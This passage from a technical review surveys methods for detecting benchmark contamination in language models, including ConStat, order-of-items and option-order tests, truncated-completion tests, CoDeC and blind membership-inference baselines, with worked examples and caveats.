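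Singh then split the tasks in half. For each model and language, he trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights), one on the answers to each half, with every answer appearing 64 times. This gave him an exposed and an unexposed version of the same model for every task, so differences in difficulty or general practice could not explain the result. He also tested each model on paraphrased tasks and on restructured ones, in which the tables, columns or data fields had new names.

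| Model and language | Unexposed (%) | Exposed (%) | Effect (points) | Effect on paraphrased tasks | Effect on restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All 12 effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, which is good evidence that exposure alone can raise a score. The size of the effects is less informative. If guesses are right about 25% of the time, the effects imply that the models recalled only 4% to 14% of the answers despite all the repetition. Singh applied the adapters at scale factors between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably weakened recall, and he cautions that the experiment does not estimate the average effect of contamination from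 the web.

The last two columns show a weakness of altered-item tests. Averaged over the four rows, the effect was 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 on the paraphrases. Comparing those two sets of scores would have revealed practically no gap, even though every model had trained on the answers. Restructuring the tasks would have revealed a gap of about 2.3 points. The design makes it easier for the effect to persist, since the key stays the same in every version and a model only has to remember its value. But a reworded exam question may also keep a distinctive name or number that works as a key.

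### Scores that do not carry over

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned the comparison of two tests into a statistical procedure. Like Yao and colleagues, they define contamination by its effect: a model is contaminated if its benchmark performance is artificially high and does not carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause. Formally, a model M is δ-contaminated on a benchmark D, relative to a reference test R, if:

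S_D(M) − H(S_R(M)) > δ

S_D and S_R are the model's scores on the benchmark and the reference test. H converts a reference test score into the expected benchmark score. To estimate H, Dekoninck and colleagues ran 20 other models on both tests and fitted a smooth curve through the results. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the benchmark. Its benchmark score is 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. They then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to see whether chance could explain the difference.

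The meaning of a positive result depends on the reference test. If the reference test is a paraphrase of the benchmark, a gap suggests that the model memorized the exact wording. If it has new questions of the same kind, the model may have learned the particular questions but not the skill. A gap against a different benchmark for the same skill is the weakest evidence, because the two tests may differ in format. Phi-2's score on GSM8K was 39 points higher than its MathQA score predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this is because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas their MathQA setup required it to choose an option immediately.

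Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on benchmark questions in various ways produced 61 usable models for validating ConStat. With new questions as the reference test, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of the models. The best rival method detected it in 71%, even with its threshold tuned on clean questions that an outsider couldn't identify. ConStat's estimates of score inflation also correlated closely with the true inflation (r² = 0.94). However, all 61 models had trained on test material, so the detection rates measure only power, not how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean model.

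Among released models, Mistral 7B scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K, in line with the GSM1k result. Llama 3 70B scored 7.6 points too high on ARC, and Yi 34B scored about 6 points too high on both ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The three top-ranked models with 7 billion parameters on a public leaderboard scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues think the selection of these models from thousands of entries may have contributed to their high scores.

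ConStat measures inflation only relative to the other models. If most of them trained on a benchmark, their inflated scores shape the fitted curve and appear normal. ConStat also used GPT-4 Turbo to write the new questions, and warns that a model probably scores higher on questions it wrote, which makes the test unreliable for GPT-4 Turbo.

ConStat's definition suits someone choosing a model, who cares whether a score can be trusted, but it is less suited to inferring what was in the corpus. A model can count as contaminated without having seen any test items, for example because its developer kept the version that happened to score best. A model that trained on the test can also pass, as Olmo 3 probably would have after training on MuSR if the reference test had consisted of new MuSR puzzles.

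### Practice on the same type of task

Developers often prepare models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. They may add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the mix of data sources that gives the best benchmark results. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and treats it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

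"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models, split into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, technical reports began to mention training on data that resembles benchmark tasks. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of leaked tests, shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on both.

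Changing the format of the questions gave similar results. Researchers usually score ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with a list of lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memory of the questions can't easily explain a lead that appears in only one format, and the newer models seem to have been mostly better at multiple choice.

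These are averages over groups of models, so they could hide a single model that had memorized MMLU. The method is still useful for investigating one open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune it. A lead that remains after all the models get the same fine-tuning is better evidence of exposure than a raw score, though it may also reflect real skill. Telling the two apart requires evidence of memorization, such as Qwen's completion of MATH-500 problems from their opening words.

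### Public against private benchmarks

Some organizations keep their test questions private so that developers can't train on them. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five points apart, and counted the months from when the first closed model reached each threshold to when the first open one did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

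Using about 110 such data points, they estimated that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. They suspect that open-weight developers leave some benchmark data in their training corpora, train with the public tests in mind, or both.

Several other things could produce the same pattern:

- The two groups of benchmarks cover different subjects. All three tests that the analysts classed as reasoning are private, so open models may just be weaker at reasoning.
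- The public scores for GSM8K and MMLU are largely the developers' own figures, so selective reporting may make the public gap look smaller.
- To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the original.
- Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, and closed companies receive the ARC-AGI questions whenever someone tests their models. Any resulting advantage would widen the private gap.

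The analysts acknowledge most of these problems. The comparison also measures only a difference between open-weight and closed developers, and closed developers may train on public tests too. It is some evidence that open-weight developers as a group train towards public tests, but we cannot tell from it which models or benchmarks are affected.

### A worked case: pelicans on bicycles

The programmer Simon Willison asks each major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image written in code. The test became so well known that people wondered whether companies were training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that a company doing so would get caught, because he would ask for other animals on other vehicles and those drawings would be notably worse. Willison (2026) admits he had made only random spot checks of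 this kind before someone else did it properly.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 drawing prompts. He ran each prompt three times on seven models, producing 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. That rank doesn't rule out training on the test, since the combination may be unusually hard to draw. Castillo therefore used a regression to estimate the difficulty of each combination and the general ability of each model. He then checked whether each of the seven models did better than expected on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together, for a total of 21 tests.

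He found no good evidence of "pelicanmaxxing". The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to significant. The largest effect for the exact combination of pelican and bicycle was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than expected on bicycles (+0.27, p = 0.022), but chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but this is weak evidence of a memorized picture because 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelican drawings did too.

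The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way. It also could not detect general training on drawing SVGs, which Google openly does, according to Castillo, and which would improve all 48 combinations. Because the regression compares each model with the average of the seven, it would also have missed training on pelicans riding bicycles if all seven companies had done it to the same extent. It would have attributed the improvement to the combination being easy to draw. The combination's low overall ranking is evidence against this, but only if a pelican on a bicycle isn't much harder to draw than a cat on a skateboard.

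## Signs of memory in a model's probabilities and completions

Some behaviours are stronger evidence of memory than a high score is, because skill is less likely to explain them. If a model can finish a test question word for word from its first half, it has probably seen the question before. A model has probably also seen a benchmark if it gives the questions a higher probability in their published order than in any shuffled order. Most tests for these signs use token probabilities, but a few need only the text the model produces.

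### Average loss and Min-K%

The simplest method scores a text by its average loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A low loss on a text may mean that the model trained on it, but predictable text also has a low loss. Any competent model can predict most of a list of weekdays, even if that particular list was not in its training data.

A later method, Min-K%, looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest. The idea is that text from the corpus rarely contains tokens with a very low probability. If E is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then:

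Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every t in E

Suppose a ten-token passage has nine tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 and one with −6, while every token in another ten-token passage has −1.05. Both passages average −1.05. With k set to 20, only the two least likely tokens in each passage count, so the first scores −3.25 and the second −1.05, and the second looks more like training text. Another variant, the zlib ratio, adjusts the loss for how much the compression program zlib can shrink the text, since highly compressible text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

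Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested all three methods on 13 models with known training data. They measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.757 for average loss, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.896 for the zlib ratio. The scores of seen and unseen datasets overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them well. On single texts rather than whole datasets, methods of this kind do barely better than chance when the seen and unseen texts are alike, according to Braun (2026) in *Excess Separability*.

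### The order of a benchmark's items

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that avoids the problem of easy text by comparing a benchmark with itself. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. A model that never saw the file has no reason to give the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The test has three steps:

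1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the published order.

The p-value, which is the probability of such a high rank if the model never saw the file, is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

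With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders, and for an unexposed model each is equally likely to rank highest. If no shuffle beats the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01, and if four do, p is 0.05. An auditor who wants a p-value below 0.01 has to run more shuffles.

Braun considers this the most statistically careful of the methods that work without the corpus. It needs no reference set and no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, but the benchmark's published order must be arbitrary. If a benchmark groups its questions by subject, neighbouring questions make each other easier to predict, and the model may give the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders for that reason alone. An auditor can fix this by shuffling only within each subject.

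The test detects a benchmark only if the model trained on the original file, with the questions in their original order. It misses a benchmark that entered the corpus as paraphrases, in a different layout or one question at a time. It would also miss contamination if a developer shuffled the questions and then trained on all of them. A low p-value is good evidence of exposure, but a high one is only weak evidence that the model never saw the questions.

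### The order of answer options

The same idea works on a single multiple-choice question. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, and the order rarely changes the meaning. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) computes the log-probability of a question with its options in each order, and flags the question as leaked if the published order has the highest value. If each order were equally likely to score highest, this method would flag one question in 24, or 4.2%, by chance.

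To check the method, they took 1,000 MMLU questions and continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on half of them. The test classified 71% of the questions correctly after one pass through the data and 91% after ten. With Qwen2 7B and questions from CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark similar to MMLU, accuracy was 60% after one pass and 97% after five.

The precision and recall figures for Llama 2 imply that, after one pass, the test also flagged about 20% of the MMLU questions left out of this training, nearly five times the rate expected by chance. Some of MMLU may have been in Llama 2's original pretraining data. Another possible explanation is that options often have a natural order, with numbers running from small to large or "all of the above" at the end, and a model may assign that order a higher probability even in a question it was not trained on. For the CMMLU questions, the implied rate was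 about 6%, close to chance.

A developer or website may have shuffled the options before the model saw them, so Ni and colleagues also built a version that doesn't rely on the published order. It flags a question if the most probable order, whichever it is, stands out clearly from the rest. This version is much weaker. Its accuracy was about 50% after one pass through the data, no better than chance, and after ten passes it was 80% for Llama 2 and 85% for Qwen2. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged roughly 16% to 30% of the questions left out of training.

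Ni and colleagues ran both versions on 35 open-weight models and four benchmarks, and found the most leakage in the Qwen family. The exact ranks are not very informative, because they are based on the weaker version and the models differed little on MMLU. The result for CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, is far more convincing. The published-order test flagged 42% of its test questions for Qwen2-72B, and the rates for Qwen models were almost ten times those for other families. CMB questions have five options, which can be ordered in 120 ways, so the test would flag less than 1% by chance. A natural order of options can't explain the gap between families, because all the models got the same questions.

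*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also points to a risk of leakage in Qwen models, using a test of whether a model can reproduce the text of the answer options. The test showed more signs of leakage for MMLU than for HellaSwag across the models in the paper.

### Completing truncated items

The most direct test is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) did this with several mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. One problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

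The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem when given the first 60%. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

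Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so the models can't have been trained on AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, and they completed none of those problems. If they were just good at predicting how mathematics problems end, they would have completed some of them. This is about as clear as evidence of exposure gets without access to the corpus. The models also completed almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a model doesn't necessarily memorize a benchmark because it is old and public.

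A longer opening makes the rest of a problem easier to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems, because the last few words of a question are sometimes obvious. An auditor therefore needs new problems of the same kind to measure how often a model succeeds by guessing.

Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers. Given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A right answer doesn't show that the corpus contained the solution, because a model that has recalled the whole question can then solve it in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues suspect that the corpus did contain solutions, because Qwen's responses included coherent worked reasoning and Python code.

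Wu and colleagues looked into this because other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. They reproduced the result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. They conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers. That may be right, but long arithmetic expressions are quite unlike MATH-500 problems, and a good part of the improvement on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format. The completions are better evidence of exposure to the benchmark than the reward experiments.

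Completion tests miss much of a model's training data, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, particularly if the text appeared in the corpus only once. Post-training can also stop a model from reciting text it has memorized.

### Filling in surprising words

Another approach is to hide one word of a text and ask the model for it. This works best with words that are almost impossible to guess from the context. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, find such words by their surprisal:

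I(wₜ) = −log P(wₜ | context)

The researchers can't read these probabilities from a closed model, so they use BERT, a small older model that is unlikely to have memorized the text. They pick words that BERT gives a low probability or ranks far down its list of guesses, and may then drop any that other small models can guess. They hide each remaining word in turn, such as "hexagon" in a passage whose writer had used it as an insult. They then ask the target model to fill in the word and count the successes.

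Ravichander and colleagues tested this on passages from famous books, which the models had probably seen, and from books published in 2023, after the models' training cutoffs. They counted a passage as memorized if the model recovered at least two words. When they chose the surprising words by rank, the test flagged 64% of the famous passages for GPT-4 and, judging by the reported precision, about 13% of the new ones. A test in which the model continued a passage from its first 50 words flagged 64% and 48%, so it was far worse at telling the two groups apart. For the open-weight Llama 2 70B, the surprising-word test flagged only about 7% of the famous passages and 4% of the new ones.

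The results for news were weaker. Ravichander and colleagues compared 100 articles from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI with 100 CNN articles from 2023. For GPT-4, the best version of the test flagged only 14 of the New York Times articles, and 70% of its flags were correct. For GPT-3.5, the test did little better than guessing, and some versions did worse than guessing.

The method needs no token probabilities, and it still works when a model no longer reproduces long passages. But a model can predict an odd word in a famous book if its training data included reviews and quotations but not the book. Many benchmark questions are also short and plainly worded, so they contain few surprising words to hide.

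### CoDeC: adding another item from the same dataset

Zawalski and colleagues developed Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which measures how a model's predictions on a dataset item change when another item from the same dataset comes before it in the prompt. If the model hasn't trained on the dataset, the extra item usually improves its predictions by showing the dataset's style, format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the dataset has already learned these, so the extra item adds little. It may also interfere with the model's memory of the exact wording, and the predictions often get slightly worse.

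For a dataset D with N items, the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's average log-probability per token for an item x on its own. Zawalski and colleagues call this the model's confidence.
2. Pick another item from D at random, put it in front of x, and compute the average for x again. The tokens of the added item don't count.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for every item. The score is the share of items for which Δ is negative:

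S(D) = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the context lowered confidence and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Zawalski and colleagues also ignored the first ten tokens of x, where the change of text disturbs the predictions, and averaged Δ over five random choices of context.

Here is an invented example with six items and two models:

| Item | Model A alone | Model A with context | Δ | Model B alone | Model B with context | Δ |
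|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.95 | +0.15 | −1.20 | −1.26 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −1.80 | −1.84 | −0.04 | −0.95 | −1.03 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −2.45 | −2.20 | +0.25 | −1.60 | −1.30 | +0.30 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −1.52 | +0.08 | −0.80 | −0.82 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −1.93 | +0.07 | −1.10 | −1.15 | −0.05 |
| 6 | −1.75 | −1.60 | +0.15 | −1.05 | −1.09 | −0.04 |

Context lowered Model A's confidence in one of six items and Model B's in five, giving scores of 17% and 83%. Model B's average change was slightly positive because its confidence in item 3 rose so much, but CoDeC counts only the direction of each change. A real test needs more items, and about 100 are enough for a stable score.

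Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence of it, and scores in between as ambiguous. They chose these limits because nearly all the training datasets they tested scored above 80% and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. Across the 13 models with known training data, the AUC was 0.999. When they fine-tuned four models on various datasets, every score rose above 90%.

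A high CoDeC score means that the model trained on the dataset or on something very similar to it, such as synthetic questions in the same style. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on some MMLU questions, the score was also very high for MMLU questions they had held back. Training on a benchmark is therefore hard to hide by paraphrasing its questions, but CoDeC can't identify which items a model saw or establish that the test items themselves were in the corpus.

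Zawalski and colleagues then tested more than 40 released models. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B are a useful check because Alibaba has disclosed that it trained Qwen2.5 on the training split of GSM8K and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. Pythia 12B is older than all these benchmarks except GSM8K, and its training corpus is older than GSM8K too.

| Text | Qwen2.5-7B score (%) | Pythia 12B score (%) |
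|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training split | 68 | 5 |
| GSM8K test split | 20 | 6 |
| MATH-500 questions | 70 | 5 |
| AIME 2024 | 62 | 3 or below |
| AIME 2025 | 6 | 3 |

The pattern fits both Alibaba's disclosure and the completion results. But the 80% limit would not have flagged the GSM8K training split, which Qwen2.5 is known to have trained on, or MATH-500, which the model can partly recite. The comparison with Pythia is more informative than the limit, and Zawalski and colleagues also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

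The test also produces false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on AIME 2025, although Meta released the model about half a year before the competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by more than three points. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because post-training had made the model so likely to end a text and switch to a chat reply that any added context lowered its confidence. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were missing from the training data lowers the score even for a dataset the model has seen, so Zawalski and colleagues advise testing only the text of the questions.

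### A version that needs only generated text

CoDeC needs token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, replaced them with a yes-or-no observation: whether the model's next token matches the real one. They give the model the true text up to a certain point and ask for the next token, once with context from the same dataset and once without. At each position j there are three possible results:

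- δⱼ = +1 if the model was wrong without the context and right with it
- δⱼ = −1 if it was right without the context and wrong with it
- δⱼ = 0 if the context made no difference

The contamination score is the share of changes that were for the worse:

S = (number of −1s) / (number of −1s + number of +1s)

In a patent from Pythia's corpus, context corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it corrected 10 and made 1 correct one wrong, for a score of 0.09.

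Context changes the prediction at only about one position in ten, so testing positions at random wastes most of the queries. If a share ρ of positions is informative, random sampling needs 1/ρ times as many queries as a method that picks only informative ones. Nobody can identify those positions in advance, but Lau and colleagues found a good way to guess them. As context, they use the openings of the three documents in the dataset that share the most words with the one they are testing. They then look for tokens in the tested document that complete a phrase of two or more tokens also found in the context. For instance, if both texts contain "method of manufacturing", then "manufacturing" is a candidate, because the model could copy it from the context. They test the 16 candidates that complete the longest shared phrases. This takes about a third as many queries as random sampling, and at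 most 3,200 queries for 100 documents.

On 11 open base models with known training data, the method distinguished whole training datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. With each model's threshold set using the other models, it detected 116 of 129 training datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. The best earlier method that needs only generated text, a test of word-for-word continuation, had an AUC of 0.732.

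The seen and unseen datasets in that comparison came from different periods, which can make them easier to tell apart. Lau and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets, so that the two groups differed only in exposure. The table compares the AUCs in these experiments with those from Zawalski and colleagues.

| Method | Zawalski and colleagues, pretrained models | Lau and colleagues, pretrained models | Lau and colleagues, random exposure |
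|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.757 | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% | 0.785 | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.896 | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| CoDeC | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| *Uncovering the Tells* | – | 0.952 | 0.858 |

CoDeC held up best. The zlib ratio fell almost to chance, so it had probably been detecting differences between the datasets. Loss and Min-K% improved because recent fine-tuning on a small amount of data leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining. In another experiment, Lau and colleagues trained Pythia 410M on GSM8K, MBPP, both or neither. The method separated the two benchmarks only when the model had trained on just one, which is good evidence that it responds to exposure.

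The signal also remained after post-training in the open models. For two Pythia models, the AUC stayed at 0.968 after fine-tuning on example conversations and after preference training. For OLMo 7B, it fell from 0.910 to 0.859. But these models are small and had fairly light post-training, and the method did much worse on commercial assistants.

Lau and colleagues tested five of those through APIs, the interfaces that let programs send text to a model, run by the models' own companies or other providers. They used prefill, which lets the user write the beginning of the assistant's reply, so that the model would continue a document instead of answering a message. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't continue the document. Without context, about 93% of their replies were in the voice of an assistant, and the expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Opus had the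 maximum contamination score of 1.00 on MATH-500, but that score came from three changed predictions in a single document. Lau and colleagues don't treat any of the Claude results as evidence of contamination.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models gave more usable results, but the scores for text they had probably seen were close to those for text from 2026:

| Text | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
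|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

DeepSeek V3 is unlikely to have seen less of Wikipedia than of Reddit posts written after its release, so the test isn't sensitive enough for these models. Kimi K2.6 also ran with some randomness in its output because the provider didn't allow the usual setting, though randomness harmed the results only modestly in the open models. Some companies have since withdrawn prefill for their newer models, so this form of the test can't be run on them.

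### Why the signal shrinks as models improve

Exposure can raise the probability of a token only as far as 1, and a strong model may be close to that already. For any token:

log p(exposed) − log p(unexposed) ≤ −log p(unexposed)

A better model predicts unseen text better, so exposure to a text can raise its log-probabilities by less. If a model that hasn't seen the text gives the right token a probability of 0.2, exposure can raise that token's log-probability by at most 1.61, compared with 0.11 if the model already gives it 0.9.

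A test that scores predictions only as right or wrong loses even more. Suppose an auditor tests 1,600 positions. If a model gets 60% of them right without context, the context could correct 640, but if it gets 98% right, the context could correct only 32. The contamination score then depends on very few changes. Lau and colleagues attribute the weak results on MMLU and other familiar text to this effect.

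Qwen2.5's CoDeC scores show the same decline. On the GSM8K training split, the score was 99% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 68% for 7 billion, 70% for 14 billion and 45% for 72 billion. By the usual thresholds, the largest model shows no evidence of contamination, although its developer says it used this data. Zawalski and colleagues argue that larger models rely less on memorization and more on general ability. They may be right, which would make the largest model's benchmark scores easier to trust, but it would also mean that a low CoDeC score is weak evidence about what was in a large model's corpus.

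The decline isn't universal. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 68% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter model, and Ni and colleagues flagged more questions for larger Qwen models than for smaller ones. Larger models can memorize more, and exact details such as an arbitrary order of options stay hard to predict however capable a model is. Lau and colleagues therefore suggest that future tests concentrate on difficult or rare passages.

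## When contamination tests give the wrong answer

Many contamination tests compare the suspect texts with a reference set, a group of similar texts that the model can't have trained on. If the two groups differ in date, style or difficulty, the test may pick up that difference, and the result will look like evidence that the model trained on the suspect texts. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. It is hard to avoid, because the easiest way to find text that a model has never seen is to collect text written after the model's release.

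### Detectors that never consult the model

WikiMIA, a standard dataset for evaluating membership inference, pairs older Wikipedia passages, which most models have trained on, with passages from 2023 onwards. On this dataset Min-K%, which looks only at a text's least probable tokens, reached an AUC of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that the method was detecting the age of the passages. They replaced the older passages with Wikipedia text that Pythia's developers had held back from training. Pythia had seen neither group, so the AUC should have been 0.5, but it was 0.7. When they compared Wikipedia text that Pythia had trained on with the held-back text, the AUC was close to 0.5.

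In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how well a detector can perform using such differences alone. They trained a simple classifier to tell the supposedly seen texts from the unseen ones by counting words, without access to a language model. This is called a blind baseline. The table compares its AUCs with those that researchers had reported for membership attacks on the same collections.

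| Texts | Blind classifier | Membership attack | Some of the telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| Copyrighted books (BookMIA) | 0.94 | 0.88 | didn, wasn |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.997 | 0.86 | ebook, online |
| Scientific papers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2007, 2010 |

The attacks could query a model and still did no better than a word count.

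Matching the dates is not enough to fix this. The Project Gutenberg books in both groups first appeared between 1850 and 1910, but the site had changed the standard text it adds to each file. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the blind classifier still scored 0.89, partly because the books uploaded later contained fewer racial slurs. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) also found that blind classifiers reliably separate the two groups, and concluded in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that the published evaluations of these attacks can't be trusted.

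A random split of one corpus removes the shift. On random splits of the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, the blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Membership attacks, including five recent ones whose developers had reported improvements, did hardly better than chance on similar data. But web text is repetitive, so the unseen texts in a random split can overlap with the training data. In one analysis that Meeus and colleagues cite, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in "unseen" Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. Removing the texts with the most overlap makes the remaining unseen texts unusual and so easier to tell apart from the training data. Strict removal raised the blind classifier's AUC to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for code.

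In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems using the published training data of OLMo 2. Their test covers nine kinds of text from pretraining, post-training and mid-training, a stage between the two that uses smaller, higher-quality datasets. They dropped any unseen text that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the corpus. Then they chose training texts that matched the remaining unseen texts in length and vocabulary and, where known, in date and quality. A blind classifier had an AUC of 0.50 on the matched texts, the same as guessing, while the best of 18 membership attacks averaged 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the attacks' AUCs changed by up to 0.42, far more than any attack had gained over guessing.

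The zlib ratio, one of the simplest methods, did as well as any. It averaged 0.59 on pretraining text, 0.78 on mid-training text and 0.67 on post-training text. Shi and colleagues attribute the mid-training peak to the type of data, because curated mathematics such as GSM8K is much easier to detect than web pages or code. That is encouraging for anyone auditing a mathematics benchmark. Even at 0.78, though, the method rates an unseen text as more suspicious than a seen one in over a fifth of comparisons.

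### The limits of strong attacks

These weak results could be the fault of the attacks. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, is much stronger because it compares a text with itself. The attacker works as follows:

1. Take a large pool of text, draw many random halves from it, and train a reference model on each half.
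2. For a text x, collect the losses of the reference models that trained on x, and separately the losses of those that didn't.
3. Compute the target model's loss on x and ask which of the two groups it fits better:

Λ(x) = p(loss | trained on x) / p(loss | not trained on x)

An easy text has a low loss in both groups, so it no longer looks suspicious merely for being easy.

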